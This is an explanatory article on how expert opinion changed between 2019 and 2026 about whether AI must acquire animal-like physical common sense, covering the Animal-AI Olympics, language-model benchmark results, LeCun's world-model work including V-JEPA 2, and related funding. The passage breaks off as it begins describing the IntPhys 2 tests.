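# Must AI match animal common sense first? How expert opinion moved from 2019 to 2026

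## 2019 and 2020: AI agents take tests designed for animals

Physical common sense is the everyday understanding of objects, space and cause that lets a person or an animal predict what will happen and act on it. People use it to catch a glass before it slides off a tray, and dogs use it to go round a fence instead of into it. AI researchers disagree about whether AI must have animal-level physical common sense before it can reach human-level intelligence. Some think it must (the prerequisite view), while others think training mainly on language can get there without it (the bypass view).

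In 2019 a research programme supported the view that AI must match animal common sense before it can reach human level. AI researchers and animal psychologists from Imperial College London, the University of Cambridge and the Universitat Politècnica de València built a simulated arena, filled it with tasks from animal laboratories, and invited programmers to enter their best AI agents in a contest. Crosby, Beyret and Halina announced the contest in *The Animal AI Olympics*, where they called animal-level intelligence "a natural stepping stone" towards human-level AI. They wrote that the field had made great progress on the hard problems and that "it is now time to tackle the easy ones".

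### Reinforcement learning and world models

Most of the agents that entered had learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a state (say, the image from a simulated camera), chooses an action according to a rule called its policy, and sometimes gets a reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward.

A model-free agent learns only which actions lead to reward in which situations. A model-based agent also has a world model, which in the simplest case is a function *f* that takes the current state and a possible action and returns the next state, *s′* = *f*(*s*, *a*). The agent can plan by using *f* to predict the result of one action, then feeding that result back in with another action. After a few rounds, it carries out the sequence that has the highest predicted reward.

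Good world models should also work in unfamiliar situations. In October 2020, *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals*, by Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues, gave the example of an agent that understands that a long, thin, rigid object can move out-of-reach food. Such an agent can use sticks and tubes it has never encountered. The model-based agents of the time were far from being able to do this. Given camera images, they typically predicted only the next few frames, pixel by pixel.

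### Why Go and Atari were weak evidence

By 2019 reinforcement learning had produced agents that beat top human players at Go and outplayed people at many Atari video games. These results were clearly weak evidence of general intelligence, because each agent was tested on the same game it had trained on, or something very close to it. DQN, the DeepMind system that first mastered a suite of Atari games, needed far more play than a person to reach a human score. A change in background colour that a person would barely notice could spoil its performance, and nothing it learned on one game carried over to a similar one.

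Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, measured how well an agent trained on one type of maze could solve others. They trained it on randomly varied two-by-two grid mazes until it solved 99% of them. It then solved 78% of three-by-three mazes, 55% of scrambled mazes and 41% of circular ones. For comparison, they trained a second agent without mazes, in arenas with more and more randomly placed walls. It solved 64% of the two-by-two mazes and 39% of the circular ones. The maze-trained agent therefore led by only two percentage points on the circular mazes, which looked very different from those it had trained on.

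### Ruling out a learned habit

Animal psychologists have worried for a century that an animal can pass a test without understanding it. A bird that gets food out of an apparatus may understand how the apparatus works, or it may have learned a habit of pulling on the left. To find out which, psychologists use a transfer test, which puts the animal in a situation it did not meet in training, where habit and understanding would lead to different behaviour. Only the first few attempts count, because with more practice the animal could learn a new habit.

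Object permanence means knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight. In a simple test, an experimenter puts food in the left-hand cup of three while the animal watches, then lets it search. Choosing the left-hand cup is weak evidence of object permanence, because an animal can pass by searching where it last saw the food, without any notion of hidden food. In a harder test, called invisible displacement, the experimenter swaps the baited cup with the empty middle one before releasing the animal, so the food moves while hidden. An animal that searches where it last saw the food now finds an empty cup on the left, while one that keeps track of the food goes to the middle.

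Even then, an agent could pass by learning only to follow the cup that the food went into. Shanahan and colleagues therefore wanted AI agents to train on a quite different task with hidden objects before taking the cup test with no further training. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues later addressed the same worry in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023). They wrote "fraudster" agents, which appear to have object permanence but do not, to test whether their measurements could detect them.

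The cup test also shows that "animal level" is a loose phrase, because a machine could match one species and still do worse than another. Children pass invisible displacement, the version in which the move is hidden, at 18 to 24 months, according to *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy*. *Oriental pied hornbills (Anthracoceros albirostris) solve invisible displacement tasks* reports that hornbills pass it too. Horses find food after a visible move but fail when the move is hidden, according to *Horses Solve Visible but Not Invisible Displacement Tasks*.

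Failures also need careful interpretation. In the trap-tube test, an animal must use a stick to get food out of a clear tube, and if it moves the food the wrong way, the food drops into a trap. In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus*, by Seed, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton, seven of eight rooks quickly learned an early version, and some then coped with rearranged tubes within a few trials. But Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) point out in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* that adult humans sometimes avoid a trap on top of the tube, even though they know food cannot fall upward into it.

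### The Animal-AI Olympics

The Animal-AI arena is a small walled floor in a physics simulator. The agent is a ball that can roll forwards and backwards and turn. It sees through one camera and senses its own speed. Green and yellow spheres stand for food, and red spheres stand for things to avoid. Some patches of floor reduce the score or end the attempt. Experimenters can build with walls, ramps, tunnels, boxes and L-shaped blocks, and can switch off the lights.

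*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which 60 teams spent four months training agents. Teams could build any practice arenas they liked from the same parts used in the tests, but they could not see the 900 tests themselves (300 tasks in three variations each). A trial submission returned only the number of tests passed. In effect, the competition measured how well agents could transfer what they had learned in practice to tasks their teams had not seen.

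For comparison, the organisers wrote a baseline agent by hand, with no learning or memory. It adds up the food-coloured and danger-coloured pixels in the left and right halves of its view, then steers towards food and away from danger.

Denys Makoviichuk's winning agent was more elaborate but used standard parts: a model-free learning method called PPO, an image-processing network, and a memory layer. Much of the work went into training. Makoviichuk designed practice arenas by hand, watched how the agent behaved on his own tests, and adjusted the arenas and rewards accordingly. He added, among other things, a small reward for upward speed, which made the agent seek out ramps. This helped on some tasks, but on at least one other, Voudouris and colleagues saw the agent circling on a large ramp when it should have been looking for hidden food.

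The table gives the percentage of tests passed. The means cover only the entries that beat the baseline overall, so they overstate how well the entries did as a whole. The best scores in different rows may come from different entries.

| Category | What the agent must do | Tests | Baseline | Best | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Reach food in a simple arena | 162 | 56.7 | 75.6 | 61.0 |
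| Y-mazes | Choose between two branches in view | 69 | 72.5 | 88.4 | 76.3 |
| Detours | Go round a barrier to reach food | 45 | 0.0 | 31.1 | 17.5 |
| Radial mazes | Avoid arms already visited | 54 | 7.4 | 51.9 | 30.5 |
| Spatial elimination | Work out where unseen food must be | 27 | 0.0 | 25.9 | 14.3 |
| Delayed gratification | Wait for a better reward | 30 | 32.1 | 50.0 | 29.0 |
| Support and gravity | Get food that is falling or propped up | 27 | 40.7 | 44.4 | 30.6 |
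| Object permanence | Find food that has gone out of sight | 90 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Numerosity | Choose the larger amount | 90 | 41.1 | 50.0 | 40.7 |
| Tool use | Push objects to free the food | 126 | 0.8 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Weak generalisation | Cope with new colours and odd layouts | 90 | 26.7 | 54.4 | 35.0 |
| Internal models | Carry on when the lights go out | 90 | 28.9 | 57.8 | 40.5 |

Agents did well when the food was in plain view and the route was simple. The best Y-maze score was 88.4%, but a baseline that only steered by pixels scored 72.5%. The tests on which this baseline scored zero are more informative. On detours and object permanence, the trained agents clearly had some ability that the baseline lacked, but not much. Nearly all agents failed the tool-use tests.

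A low score does not always mean that the agent lacked the concept a category is named for, and the gravity tasks are the clearest case. The mean entry scored ten points below the baseline on these tasks, and Crosby and colleagues found that many agents failed to recognise food in the top half of their view. The agents had presumably trained mostly with food on the floor, and had learned to identify food as something coloured in the lower part of the picture. The baseline avoided this problem because it counts coloured pixels anywhere in the view. The low scores therefore show that the agents had learned narrowly, but they are almost no evidence of whether the agents understood falling.

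Animals have solved physical versions of most of the tasks, but none has taken the simulated tests used in the contest, so the contest could not measure how far animals outperformed machines.

With equal training, having a world model made a large difference. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) trained two off-the-shelf agents for 25 million steps each on the same practice tasks, which included one version of every test task. Dreamer-v3, which learns a world model, would have come 25th of 64, while plain PPO, which has none, would have come 61st, one place behind an agent that moves at random. But Makoviichuk had won with a version of PPO trained for 70 million steps on his own practice arenas, without seeing the tests. The choice of training material seems to have mattered at least as much as the kind of agent.

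### Children in the arena

Beyret and colleagues had put human performance on the tests at close to 100%. Voudouris and colleagues checked this by having children aged 6 to 10 play 40 of the tasks online as a computer game. Of the 59 who finished, the researchers kept the 52 who had passed at least two of the four easiest tasks and compared them with the 30 competition agents that met the same standard.

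The children averaged 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. Their scores did not differ significantly on the two easiest levels, finding food in the open and choosing between visible rewards, but the children did better on the other eight. The two strongest agents scored about 49%, which put them at the 22nd percentile of the children. At least six children solved every task, so none was impossible.

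The gap is real but hard to attribute to common sense alone, partly because the testbed also measures skill at an awkward video game. The children had twice as long per task, to allow for slower reactions, and they played at home, where a parent could have helped. Older children did no better than younger ones, but children with experience of joystick games tended to score higher. The results are hardest to interpret for tasks in which the player must drag food out of a danger zone with a hook-shaped block. The children did badly at these, although babies of about ten months can pull in an object on a string. The player cannot grab anything in the arena and has to push the block or reverse into it, often without seeing the food.

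Still, the agents failed in ways the children did not. Recolouring the walls and floor of a simple task lowered their scores. The top two agents each took two tasks that required waiting for a better reward. The lights stayed on throughout the first task and went off at intervals in the second. One agent passed the first and failed the second, and the other did the reverse. Voudouris and colleagues doubted that either agent had a general ability to wait.

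### The argument from the falling rock

In their October 2020 article, Shanahan and colleagues made the fullest argument that AI must become animal-like before it becomes human-like. The agents' weak performance on the tests does not prove this claim.

The paper starts from the sentence "The falling rock smashed the bottle." To know what a rock is, a reader needs the idea of an object, a thing that takes up space, lasts through time, and has a back and an inside. The reader also needs a grasp of motion and space to know what falling is, and an idea of cause to see that the fall brought about the smash. The paper argues that understanding *any* aspect of the everyday world depends on these same few ideas.

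Many animals show some grasp of objects, space and cause without having language, so this grasp cannot depend on language. On Shanahan and colleagues' account, human language depends on it. Most tests of common sense in AI began with language instead. A typical test adds "because it was heavy" or "because it was fragile" to a sentence about a rock and a bottle, and the machine has to work out which of the two "it" refers to. Shanahan and colleagues set such tests aside. They called the common sense that animals have a prerequisite for human-level intelligence, found that the AI of the day lacked it, and proposed that agents should acquire it through long interaction with rich virtual worlds before learning language.

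Their reason for not starting with language and picking up the rest along the way was grounding, the connection through perception and action between words or symbols and the things they stand for. They suggested that an agent that pushes boxes around a simulated room has some grounding, though they admitted that this stretched the term. A system trained only on text has none, and they thought this was "arguably" an insurmountable barrier to its ever fully matching people at common sense.

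The weak point is the step from what a concept involves to when a learner must acquire it. Suppose nobody can understand the rock sentence without some idea of an object. Then a system that fully understands the sentence has that idea, but it doesn't follow that the system acquired the idea first or through physical contact with objects. It might have learned about objects and sentences together.

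Studies of development give the prerequisite view some support. Young animals of many species find partly hidden objects first, then fully hidden ones, and only later those that move out of sight, according to *Development of cognition in corvids*. If birds and children develop these abilities in the same order, perhaps the order is inherent in the subject and any learner would have to follow it. But birds and children also share much of their evolutionary history. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argued that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome, and that animals are born with highly structured brains that let them learn very fast. Chicks a few days old already pass some tests of object permanence. On Zador's account, the order in which abilities appear in a young animal may be partly a result of how it grows, and a network that starts without inborn structure need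 not follow it.

Machines had already gained abilities in a different order from animals, mastering Go before they could reliably walk around a fence. In the arena, the two best agents beat the average child on some tasks in intermittent darkness but did worse at getting around a transparent barrier. Beyret and colleagues had expected that abilities found together in animals might appear separately in AI.

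A defender of the prerequisite view can fairly reply that Go is a closed world of stones and points, and that talking sensibly about rocks and bottles is different. But the prerequisite view then depends entirely on grounding, and so on whether text alone can teach a system enough about objects, space and cause. Shanahan and colleagues had one piece of evidence on this question in 2020. GPT-3, then among the most powerful systems trained purely on text, still struggled with inferences that people find easy.

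## 2020 to 2023: language models learn common sense from text

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, five months before Shanahan and colleagues published their argument about the falling rock. OpenAI had trained the model on text, mostly from the web. GPT-3 had no camera or body, but it chose the right answer to about four in five questions on a test of everyday physical knowledge. Defenders of the prerequisite view now had to explain how a system could do this without handling objects.

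### How predicting words could teach physics

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed. If the model gave that token the probability *p*, it incurs a penalty of −ln *p*. Over a text of *n* tokens, the average penalty is

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

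and training adjusts the network to make *L* smaller.

Suppose a model has to predict the last word of "the rock landed on the bottle, which broke" in a story. A model that has learned only which words usually follow "which" might give "broke" a probability of 1 in 500, for a penalty of 6.2. A model that has also captured what rocks do to glass might give it 1 in 4, for a penalty of 1.4. People write about a world in which rocks break bottles, so a model that has captured this fact predicts their writing better, and nobody has to label the sentence as physics.

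However, the penalty doesn't depend on how the model arrived at its prediction. A model could also do well by learning that "broke" is common near "rock" and "bottle", without learning what fell on what. Animal psychologists face the same problem with the bird that has learned to pull on the left.

Text also suits this kind of training better than video does. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, explained why on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024. The next token comes from a finite list, so a network can output a probability for each entry, but nobody knew how to do this properly for all the possible next frames of a video. In an interview for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun said he had concentrated on video because he believed that success there would make everything else possible, but it turned out to be much harder than text. Work on language therefore advanced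 faster partly for technical reasons, and researchers who moved to it had not necessarily decided that physical experience was unimportant.

Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* that models can learn common sense from text. He found it unsurprising that a model could learn everyday physics from the web, which is full of descriptions of objects and accidents involving them. Readers could likewise develop a feel for a universe with strange physics from a detailed enough science-fiction novel.

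His evidence came from conversations with LaMDA, a Google chatbot trained on web pages. He told it that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle and "it broke", then asked what broke. LaMDA answered that the bottle had. When he said he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, LaMDA answered that the violin had broken. The two answers show that LaMDA was not always naming the object underneath, but they are a small sample, and it could have been naming whichever object breaks more often in web pages.

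Agüera y Arcas thought text was an inefficient way to learn. Language models need so much of it that people must learn far faster, and he thought having a body might be one reason. But he doubted that intelligence requires a body.

### What text might leave out

One worry is that more text may not supply the most basic facts, because writers leave out what readers already know. People write about the glass that slid off a tray, but hardly anyone writes that when a waiter carries a tray, the glasses on it move too.

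Yonatan Bisk and colleagues built *PIQA* (2019), a written test of physical common sense, partly to make this point. They found that the best language models of the time did not understand some of the most basic physical properties. They thought knowledge should come from interacting with the world, with language used afterwards to communicate it. They foresaw that a model might match people on PIQA after heavy training on similar questions, but wrote that this was "very much not the point".

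Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a deeper objection in 2020. They argued that a model trained only on text learns the form of language, which is the words and their order, but cannot learn what they mean. On their view, meaning connects form to something outside language, which such a model never encounters. Test scores cannot settle this, because a correct written answer also consists only of words in order.

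Agüera y Arcas replied that people should stop talking about fake understanding until someone can say how to tell it from the real kind. He also pointed to Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf and wrote vividly about colours that she knew only through language, linking pink to a baby's cheek and brown to earth mould. The example supports him only in part, because Keller had touch, smell and a body, and could tie colour words to things she had felt. Her case shows that language can extend a grounded understanding of the world, but not that it can replace one.

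*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk et al., 2020) argued that adding ever more data and hardware was "not the path forward". It noted that doubling a model's size had recently raised the best score on LAMBADA by only 1.5%. In that test, a model must use a whole passage to supply its last word. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, disagreed, citing a result on the same test. GPT-3, about ten times the size of the previous record holder, raised the best score from 68% to 76%.

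Yet Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, accepted much of the argument about experience. They wrote that language models lacked much context about the world because they were not grounded in video or physical interaction. They expected pure text prediction to hit limits eventually, and suggested adding images. They therefore did not hold the strictest form of the bypass view, that text alone is enough.

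### GPT-3 and GPT-4 on common-sense tests

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Each prompt included a few solved examples, but neither model had extra training for the tests.

| Test | What the model must do | Guessing | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Choose the workable way to do an everyday task | 50 | 82.8 | – | over 92 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the sensible ending to a story or set of instructions | 25 | 79.3 | 95.3 | 95.6 |
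| Winograd | Work out which of two things a pronoun refers to | 50 | 88.6 | – | slightly above GPT-3 |
| WinoGrande | Fill a blank with the right one of two things | 50 | 77.7 | 87.5 | 94.0 |

On PIQA, GPT-3 beat the previous best score of 79.4%, set by a model trained specially for the test. GPT-3 had not trained heavily on similar questions, so its result was more awkward for Bisk and colleagues than the one they had discounted in advance. But making the model larger raised its PIQA score only slowly. Brown and colleagues also noticed informally that GPT-3 had special difficulty with "common sense physics", such as whether cheese will melt if you put it in the fridge.

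GPT-3's score of 82.8% on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, seems inconsistent with its trouble with the cheese question, partly because people tend to read too much into multiple-choice scores. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. By this formula, GPT-3 knew about 66% of the PIQA answers. It also only had to assign a higher probability to one given option than to the other, whereas the cheese question offers no options to compare.

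Models can also score well by using shortcuts. By 2019 the best models scored over 90% on Winograd problems, the pronoun puzzles that Shanahan and colleagues had set aside. Other researchers then built WinoGrande from similar problems chosen to be hard for language models. The best model scored only 79.1% on it, while people scored 94%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). Models had evidently been solving many of the older problems from wording that gave away the answer. GPT-3 also scored 11 points lower on WinoGrande than on the older problems.

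Some test questions also appeared in GPT-3's training text. OpenAI tried to remove them, but a bug left many in, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues therefore flagged questions that shared a run of 13 words with the training text and checked how GPT-3 did without them. They flagged 29% of PIQA questions, and GPT-3 scored three points lower without them. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the flagged questions may simply have been easier. They found 132 of the 273 Winograd problems in the training text, but GPT-3's score fell by only 2.6% without them. Memorised questions probably account for a few points of these scores, but not for most of GPT-3's success.

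OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported a HellaSwag score for GPT-4 that was almost as high as people's. On WinoGrande, GPT-4 still scored 6.5 points lower than people, and correcting for guesses doubles that gap to 13 points. The report's table of standard benchmarks did not include PIQA, the test most directly about the physical world.

GPT-4 is also a poor test of what a model can learn from text alone, because it takes images as well and OpenAI did not disclose its training data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained, in a post that Communications of the ACM republished, that without such details nobody could explain its successes or predict its failures. Images probably did not matter much on WinoGrande, where PaLM, a Google model trained only on text, had already scored 85.1%, about two points below GPT-4. On HellaSwag, the best earlier language models scored about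 ten points below GPT-4. Images could have made more of a difference there, as could greater size or better data.

### The object on the pushed table

In January 2022, LeCun gave an example on Lex Fridman's podcast of what text might leave out. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will move with it. This is obvious to everyone, and LeCun believed that no text explains it. He concluded that no model trained on text would ever learn it, not even a "GPT 5000".

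Even if LeCun was right about the texts, his conclusion does not follow. A model can learn a fact that no sentence states if many other sentences depend on it. For example, characters in novels bump into tables and spill the wine, and advice on moving house includes taking the lamp off the desk first. A model that has learned why such sentences make sense has most of what it needs to answer LeCun's question.

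Chatbots now answer LeCun's question correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may have seen the answer in training. LeCun gave it along with the question, and transcripts of the conversation went online before later models trained on the web. Many of those models also learned from images. LaMDA's few answers about the bowling ball are more direct evidence of what text alone can teach.

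A better test would change the situation, as animal psychologists do. The tester might jerk the table away suddenly, put a ball on it instead of a book, or hang the lamp above it instead of standing it on top. A model that had only memorised the rule that things move with the table would get these cases wrong.

In March 2024 LeCun made a more quantitative case on the Lex Fridman Podcast. A large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 20 million bytes a second, so the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times the model's training data. LeCun thought a system could probably build a world model by prediction, but most probably not by predicting words.

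Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may carry more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun agreed, but said this counted against text, because a system that learns by prediction needs repetition in its data to find the underlying structure. He may be right that a system would learn better from video. But a learner does not need every byte that reaches a child's eye, and comparing byte counts does not show how many are enough to learn that an object on a table moves when the table does.

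In the same conversation, Fridman asked whether a language model could plan a trip from New York to Paris, step by step. LeCun said it could, down to the level that words can describe, provided it had trained on similar cases, but that it could not work out in words how to stand up from a chair. This different limit concerns controlling a body, and it is much easier to defend than his claim about the table, which concerned a fact that can be stated in one sentence. He kept his broader view, and in April 2026, according to Brown University (2026), he was still arguing that world models must learn from images, video, audio and other data besides text.

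Marcus had drawn a similar conclusion from questions that GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, got wrong. In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked an advanced version of GPT-3 the same questions. He also asked a similar new question for each, to check whether OpenAI had added the right answers by hand, and concluded that it had not. He took the results as a sign that larger models would keep fixing such mistakes.

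In *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, Alexander also criticized the reasoning behind the questions. He understood Marcus to think that any system that made such ridiculous mistakes must lack a model of the world. Alexander answered that people do not have neat world models either, only something complicated and messy. He was right that a model's mistake does not show that its training method can never teach the ability it lacks. But correct answers to one list of questions do not show how a model will do on the next list, so his new questions were the more useful half of the test.

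### What language researchers believed in 2022

Prominent voices such as LeCun, Marcus and Agüera y Arcas can be a poor guide to a whole field. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed natural language processing researchers in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Of the 480 people who completed the survey, they reported results for the 327 who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible.

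Of the researchers who took a side, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The figure rose to 67% for a model that could also learn from other sources, such as images or data from sensors and motors. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, so some who believed text could teach it would not have accepted a HellaSwag score as proof.

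Researchers overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in scaling. Only 17% agreed that existing methods, scaled up with the data and computing power that might exist this century, could solve any important problem in the field. On average, respondents had guessed that 47% would agree. This was the survey's largest gap between actual and predicted opinion. Anyone who judged the field by its most talked-about work would have wrongly concluded that most researchers had come to believe in scaling.

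The 51% figure may be too high because the survey overrepresented Americans, who agreed more often than Europeans (61% against 31%). Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined, and did not ask about physical common sense or animals. They ran the survey only once, before the release of ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether opinion had moved since 2019.

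### Shanahan's surprise

First-hand accounts of a change of mind are rarer than benchmark scores, but Shanahan gives one in *Large Language Models*. He writes that GPT-3 caught his attention because it was capable of in-context learning, meaning that it could continue a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. He would not have expected this from a system that had learned only to predict the next word.

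Brown and colleagues had shown this with invented words. They gave GPT-3 a few solved examples, told it that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and asked for a sentence using the word. It wrote of people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes" and then went outside for ice cream. The grammar is slightly off, but GPT-3 used the word sensibly after one definition. Brown and colleagues thought it had probably learned invented words on the spot, but for many other tasks they could not tell whether it was learning something new or recognising something from its training.

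Shanahan still stresses that language models predict tokens, whereas people and other animals interact with a three-dimensional world of objects. A basic chatbot cannot find things out by acting on the world and adjusting to what happens. He thinks developers could overcome this limitation in various ways.

The 2020 article's conclusion about grounding applied to systems trained on text alone. Shanahan's later remark sounds more optimistic, but it allows for language models that gain other ways of dealing with the world. He changed his mind about how much next-word prediction can produce, but he does not report changing his mind about whether text alone is enough.

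## 2024 to 2026: world models and embodiment return to the debate

In 2024 language models took the tests that reinforcement-learning agents had mostly failed in 2019. In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) let Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro control an agent in the Animal-AI arena. They ran each model three times on each of the 40 tasks that the children had played. None of the models had any practice in the arena.

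At each turn, the model received a picture of the arena and wrote a short script. "Go" moved the agent a specified number of steps, "Turn" rotated it a specified number of degrees, and "Think" let the model write out its reasoning. A program ran the script and sent back a new picture.

The models passed some tasks on the two easiest levels and only scattered tasks on the harder ones. They never beat the ten best entries from 2019, and the children did better throughout. When Mecattaf and colleagues added a worked example to the prompt, scores on the first three levels barely changed overall.

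Difficulty with steering explains some of the gap. The models got only one picture per script, so a model that turned all the way around never saw food lying to its side. They often lined up almost correctly with the food, rolled past it and had to use more turns to come back. To save money, the researchers allowed at most 30 scripts per task, whereas the children and the 2019 agents could act at every moment until time ran out. The children could also learn from one task to the next, while the models started each one afresh.

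The low scores are therefore weak evidence about what the models understood. The passes also matter, because the 2019 agents needed millions of steps of practice, and a model that reaches food with none must be using something it learned elsewhere. Newer models have long since replaced all three, but nobody appears to have published a rerun.

### Three meanings of "world model"

Many critics of language models now say that AI needs a world model, but they use the term differently. Some mean a predictor that an agent uses to plan, as in model-based reinforcement learning. Others mean a representation of the world that forms inside a language model as it learns to predict text. Companies that generate video often mean a system that produces realistic footage or a scene that a user can explore. A language model could represent a room internally and still be useless for planning a robot's route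 across it.

The best-known evidence for internal representations comes from Othello-GPT, a small network built like a language model, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, and these could identify which squares held which colour of disc. When the researchers altered the activity to match a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board, so it was evidently using the representation to make its predictions.

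In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes through New York. The networks learned to give valid directions nearly all the time, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from those directions contained streets that could not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%, whereas a driver with a proper mental map would have taken another route.

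A network can learn the structure behind a sequence by predicting the sequence, but good predictions don't prove that it has learned that structure. The detour exposed the difference because it was a transfer test. Neither study shows how a chatbot represents a table or a glass, because an Othello board is far simpler than a kitchen and neither network learned from ordinary language.

### How LeCun's design works

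LeCun wants a world model for planning. In 2022 he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which is meant to get around the difficulty of predicting video. A network that predicts every pixel of the next frame has to predict the position of each leaf on a tree. JEPA predicts a summary of the frame, which can omit such details.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, tested the idea at Meta in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained an encoder, a network that turns a piece of video into an array of numbers. They hid patches of each video and trained a second network to predict the encodings of the hidden patches from the visible ones. An encoder that gave every video the same encoding would make prediction perfect but useless, so they took the target encodings from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which training could not adjust directly. The training set contained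 more than a million hours of video and no information about actions.

At this point the system could fill in missing parts of a video but had no information about the effects of a robot's movements. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and the position of its gripper in each frame. This predictor takes the current encoding, the gripper's state and an action, and predicts the next encoding.

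To set the arm a task, a person supplies a photograph of the goal, which the encoder turns into *z*₉. The system then looks for the action, or sequence of actions, that minimises

‖*P*(*a*; *s*, *z*) − *z*₉‖₁

which is the difference between the predicted encoding and the goal's, added up over all the numbers in the array. It tries many random actions, keeps the best, samples new ones near those, and repeats. The arm makes the first move, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

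Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements and has no separate predictor. The table shows the percentage of successful trials.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
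| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 |

V-JEPA 2 was clearly better at handling objects, though the individual figures are rough. Oddly, the arm picked up and placed the box in 65% of trials but grasped it in only 25% of trials when grasping was the whole task. Success must have depended a good deal on the details of each setup, and perhaps on luck.

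The researchers also adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, to plan for the same kind of arm. It took four minutes to choose each action, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never managed to pick up and place either object. Because generating video is slow, Cosmos considered only a tenth as many candidate actions in each round. The comparison supports LeCun's view that an agent can plan better without predicting every pixel, at least when computing power is limited.

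But people had done part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave the system extra photographs of the gripper holding the object and then of the object near its destination. In the timing comparison, the system planned only one action ahead. A dog going round a fence has to move away from its food first, and an arm that always chooses the action that seems to bring it closest to its goal would struggle to find such a route. Assran and colleagues wrote that longer plans were hard because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the plan's length. They also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked.

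Shanahan and colleagues wanted agents to learn through long interaction with virtual worlds, but V-JEPA 2 learned almost everything from video. It needed less than three days of robot video to connect what it had learned to action. If this approach keeps working, physical common sense may still matter as much as the prerequisite view holds, but a machine could get most of it without a body.

### AMI Labs and the money behind world models

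LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). In March 2026 his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), announced that it had raised $1.03 billion to build systems centred on world models. Investors valued the company, then less than three months old, at $3.5 billion before the new money, as Bloomberg reported in *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI Labs says its founding belief is that "real intelligence does not start in language".

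LeCun had argued for the same approach for years, and Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) already named "advanced machine intelligence (AMI)" as the goal while he worked there. Investors were now willing to put a billion dollars into the approach outside a large technology company.

Louis Castricato's case looks more like a real change of mind. After studying language models for more than seven years, he began to feel he was reaching a dead end, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). But he is one researcher, and a story about start-ups is likely to feature people who have switched.

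Funding totals for "world models" also combine investments in different approaches. In June 2026 Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD joined a €267 million round for Odyssey ML, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). Odyssey builds simulations of the physical world, while JEPA is designed not to reproduce every visible detail. An investor could back either approach without thinking that language models have reached their limit.

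### Testing what models see

If training on video gives a system physical common sense, V-JEPA 2 should do well on tests of it. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method psychologists use with babies, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. Its 1,416 short videos cover four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths, and do not pass through one another.

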